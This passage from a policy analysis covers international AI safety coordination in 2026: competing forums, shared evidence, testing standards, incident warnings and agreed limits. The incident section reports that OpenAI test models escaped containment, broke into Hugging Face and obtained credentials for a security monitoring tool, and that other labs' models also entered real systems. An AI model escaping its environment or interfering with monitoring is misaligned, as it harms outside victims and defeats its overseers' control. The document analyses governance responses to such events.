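The researchers see a second pole, based on sovereignty and development, forming around WAICO. In June 2026 they predicted that WAICO would attract mainly developing countries and set no political condition for membership, and both predictions have held so far.

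The distance between the poles partly reflects the formula, which subtracts safety from development. A body that emphasizes both therefore scores near the middle. This makes the two goals look like opposites, though a country that learns to test AI systems gains both capacity and safety. The paper acknowledges that its authors chose the two axes and have not formally tested whether other coders would give the same scores.

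Neither study measures whether having more institutions makes AI safer. The four tasks of safety coordination are a more direct test.

### Shared evidence

Governments have made the most progress on shared evidence. The countries that met at Bletchley in 2023 commissioned a series of scientific reports on general-purpose AI. More than 100 experts contributed to the second full report, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl). Its expert panel included nominees from 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU. The panel gave only technical feedback and did not endorse any policy, according to the report.

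The British government commissioned the International AI Safety Report and its AI Security Institute provides the secretariat, so it suffers politically if the report looks like a Western project. The range of countries on the report's panel helps counter that impression. IISD, a think tank on sustainable development, lists China among the countries with a panel member, along with Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya, which have also signed the WAICO agreement. The United States is not on the list. It backed the first report but, as Bengio confirmed, declined to back the second.

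The UN Scientific Panel's preliminary report covers many of the same topics, and Bengio co-chairs that panel too. The duplication has not confused governments with conflicting messages. Participants in a Brookings discussion on 23 July 2026, summarized by Tanner and colleagues, saw shared concerns emerging, including biosecurity, job losses, deepfakes and cyberattacks. Both reports also find gaps in how developers measure and reduce risks before release.

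With two reports, the work can also continue if one loses its funding or political support. China takes part in both processes, and American opposition has not stopped either. But the second report is a weaker check on the first when the same scientist leads both.

The biggest gap in the evidence concerns how leading developers reduce risks internally, and it has little to do with who convenes the experts. Participants in the Brookings discussion complained that they could see little of this work beyond what the companies publish. They suggested deciding which information should be public and which should go only to evaluators and official institutions, but no scientific panel can make a company hand over either kind.

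### Comparable testing

Testing is the clearest case of China and the United States working in separate groups. In November 2024 the United States founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes with Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the EU. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

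The network has kept producing technical work under its new name. In February 2026 it published a list of agreed practices and open questions on automated tests. It finished its first full guidance around the time of a July meeting in Seoul, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance explains how outside evaluators should define a test's purpose, choose benchmarks, record their settings and get a model to show its full ability. These details matter because two teams can get different results from the same model if one gives it more time or better tools.

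China is not a member of the network. MacCarthy and Schonander call its exclusion unfortunate, but the American government has presented the network partly as a way to compete. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says American participation aims to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". That stated aim would make it hard for Washington to invite a Chinese institute, even as an observer.

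Chinese research institutions have formed their own group, CnAISDA, alongside the network. It held a safety session at the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai, with Bengio among the guests. There, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) and its partners released the *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework*. It adds international cooperation and the prevention of frontier AI risks to voluntary commitments that Chinese companies had made in 2024. CAICT plans to follow up through disclosure and testing.

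CAICT has also worked through the ITU. In September 2025, it joined China Mobile, Zhejiang Lab and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences in proposing that an ITU standards group approve general criteria for assessing foundation models (ITU, 2025). These are large models on which developers build many applications. The ITU approved the standard that December, the same month the other network took its new name.

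The ITU's standard for assessing AI foundation models sets out how to prepare a test, run it and analyze the results. According to CADE's *ITU publishes new standard for assessing AI foundation models*, it covers functionality, accuracy, reliability, security, interactivity and practical use. CAICT followed this in July 2026 by launching the International Initiative on Co-building Foundation Model Evaluation Ecosystems in Geneva. The initiative's value will depend on who accepts its invitation to pool testing resources.

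The two sets of guidance don't obviously contradict each other. The ITU presents its family of standards in *Foundation Models Evaluation & Assessment* largely as a guide for industry in testing and choosing products. The network's guidance focuses more on finding out what a model can do when evaluators push it. A country could use both, but a ministry that bought a model because it met the ITU criteria might wrongly assume that someone had also checked it for dangerous capabilities.

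The two sides also have some connections. The United States belongs to the ITU. The ITU work program *Assessment criteria for foundation models* (2025) lists links with the main international standards committee on AI and with IEEE, an engineers' association. Kenya is the only country that both belongs to the testing network and has signed the WAICO agreement. Kenyan experts could compare the two groups' methods if their partners let them share the details.

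Rival standards are more likely for AI agents, where the rules are still unsettled. The testing network plans to focus on agents next. According to CADE's *ITU launches focus group on trust and identity for autonomous AI agents*, the ITU has started a group on the identity and trustworthiness of agents that will also work on security benchmarks and continuous assessment. The group plans to meet in Paris in November 2026 and in Geneva in January 2027. NIST, the American standards institute, has also promised to work on agent standards. Participants in the Brookings discussion thought the United States and China might split over agents.

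Both groups could check whether they are splitting by testing the same open model, which anyone can download without permission, and publishing where their results differ. If an agent passed one test and failed the other, developers would have a reason to choose whichever test suited them, and governments would know which parts of the methods to reconcile.

### Notice of incidents

Most existing arrangements for reporting AI incidents collect information afterwards and do not warn people in other countries. The planned US-China channel is the main exception. California's SB 53 includes public reporting on four categories of risk, and state officials have coordinated with New York on what counts as an incident. The OECD has a taxonomy of incidents. At the G7 summit in June 2026, leaders discussed sharing incident information, but their final texts did not mention the G7's own framework for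 company reports.

A breach in July 2026 shows what happens without a common system. Models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face announced the intrusion first. It could tell that an AI agent was responsible but did not know whose (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). OpenAI came forward about a week later, on 21 July. It called the breach an "unprecedented cyber incident" and promised to support a joint investigation (Fatimah, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, 2026).

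OpenAI might have been able to warn others sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that the agents got into some of the company's own systems and obtained credentials for a security monitoring tool. An agent that interferes with monitoring could delay a developer from discovering an escape and warning others. Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their models had also entered real systems during tests.

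Other countries learned about the breach mainly from public statements. On 31 July, Thailand's cyber emergency team, ThaiCERT, published *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026), which drew on OpenAI's disclosures and said that more organizations had been affected than the company first reported. Europe responded more slowly, but with legal force. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the European Commission's AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient.

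The Commission was still assessing the companies' replies on 6 December (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Formal investigations could lead to fines of up to 3% of annual sales, but lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers what happens in such tests (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). A fine would give companies a reason to prevent the next escape, but it would come too late to warn a victim.

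If an AI agent again left an American company's test environment and this time entered a hospital's network abroad, the warning would go through different channels depending on the country.

| Hospital's location | Likeliest route | First recipient | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | The planned US-China channel | Officials whom neither government has named | No published deadline |
| EU | The developer or American officials contact EU authorities | The AI Office or a national cyber team | Uncertain; after the July breach, the AI Office's questions became public 12 weeks after OpenAI came forward |
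| Kenya | Contacts between national cyber teams or testing institutes | The Kenyan cyber team or institute | Depends on personal contacts |
| Thailand | A public announcement or contacts between cyber teams | ThaiCERT or the general public | In July, ThaiCERT was still relaying new details ten days after OpenAI came forward |

No AI dialogue would be the quickest route in any of these cases. The UN Global Dialogue meets once a year at most, the testing network deals with methods, and WAICO's agreement has no procedure for incident warnings. National cyber teams would be better because they already handle urgent warnings about ordinary attacks. The AI forums could help by agreeing on what such a warning should contain: the model involved, when it escaped, which systems it reached, how to stop it and whom to call at the company.

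Someone would also have to identify the model. Chesterman argues for minimum transparency rules that would let people trace an AI system's actions to a person, company or state. With such rules, Hugging Face might have been able to call OpenAI directly instead of waiting for it to come forward. The ITU's new group on agent identity could work on the technical side, if American developers take part.

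Competition between conveners did not cause the delay in July, because none of them had taken on the job of passing warnings. But competition could make that gap harder to close. If Washington, Beijing, Brussels and the UN each design their own form, a company dealing with an emergency might have to fill in four. The compatible incident reports that Costa Rica proposed in Geneva would avoid this without putting everyone under one organization.

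### Agreed limits

Governments have made the least progress on limits on AI. The main steps so far are the Biden-Xi statement on nuclear weapons and the plan ministers made in Seoul to set thresholds. Guterres's four priorities at the Geneva dialogue were red lines, safety, capacity and transparency, according to IISD.

Chesterman considers this the main deficit in global AI governance, especially the lack of red lines for systems that people could not control or contain. He thinks existing human rights and product liability laws can deal with many other harms. Those lines are hard to choose, though. Chesterman describes Maas as skeptical of banning AI techniques, because most also have harmless uses, and as preferring to focus on capabilities. A rule against letting models copy themselves without permission would follow that approach, but governments would still need to agree on a test for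 it.

China and the United States can accept a joint text as long as it sets no limit. On 24 July 2026, China hosted an AI forum in Chengdu that produced a statement in the name of APEC's member economies, which include both countries. The statement encourages safety-first development, the exchange of best practices, and open-source models with strong safeguards (APEC, 2026). It does not define any capability as too dangerous to release.

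A single forum would probably not have done better. The UN weapons talks bring the United States and China together under agreed rules, but American and Russian opposition still prevented negotiations on a binding treaty in November. Chesterman argues that major changes to global institutions usually need a crisis, as the founding of the UN did, though he also cites the quick agreement on ozone. The Hugging Face breach led to questions and disclosures but has not produced an international limit on what companies may test.

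### Damage from the rivalry itself

The US-China rivalry would limit safety coordination even if the UN hosted every meeting on AI. The United States would still have reasons to restrict its best models, and American officials would still hesitate to show China how they test them. MacCarthy and Schonander report that in mid-July 2026, after lifting its controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, the US government still limited the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users. On its face, that rule shut out foreign testing institutes, even those of close allies, whatever forum they belonged to.

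Research ties also follow the rivalry. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (2026) measures how other countries' AI researchers connect with the United States and China through joint work and exchanges of knowledge. It finds that major producers of AI research such as Britain and Germany integrate with the United States but not with China. It also describes the China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022 and under which American authorities investigated researchers working in the United States. Even if a new summit host introduced scientists from rival countries, it could not promise that working together would be safe for their careers.

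Users can still adopt AI models from the rival country without any agreement between the US and Chinese governments. After the July breach by OpenAI's models, Hugging Face ran an open Chinese model on its own machines to help it respond, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026).

### Damage from competing conveners

The clearest drawback of having so many conveners is the time their meetings take up. A government following the meetings of summer 2026 would have needed people in France, Washington, Geneva and China within six weeks. In Geneva, a long-running UN forum on the information society overlapped with the two AI meetings. A large foreign ministry can send different people to each event, but a small one may have to choose between events or send a diplomat who can't judge the technical proposals.

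Civil society groups face the same problem with less money. At a meeting in Geneva organized by the Global Network Initiative and an Indian university center, participants raised the shortage of funding in the Global South and asked for a more than symbolic role. Organizers could reduce this burden by holding related meetings together, paying for travel and letting people contribute online, none of which requires merging institutions.

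Competition between conveners can also damage cooperation that the US-China rivalry alone would have allowed. The State Department's objection to double membership could have that effect. If Kazakhstan or Kenya had to leave one group to stay in another, the two sides would lose people who can explain each other's methods. The contest for members would cause that loss, rather than the rivalry itself, because sharing a method for testing agents does not give China restricted chips.

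Several participants in the Brookings discussion feared that Pax Silica and WAICO together would deepen a two-bloc view of AI governance. That fear was reasonable as a concern about how officials think, but membership in the two groups doesn't yet fit the two-bloc view. About 130 of the UN's 193 members belong to neither group, and members of each group endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. Still, the two groups include the countries with most of the computing power, chips and leading models, so a split between them would matter more than their numbers suggest.

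States outside both groups can make that split less likely by refusing to treat technical work as a sign of loyalty. For example, they could write the same incident-reporting form into their purchasing contracts with American and Chinese suppliers. A company that wanted to sell to all of these states would then have to use the form, whichever government had hosted the meeting where they agreed on it.
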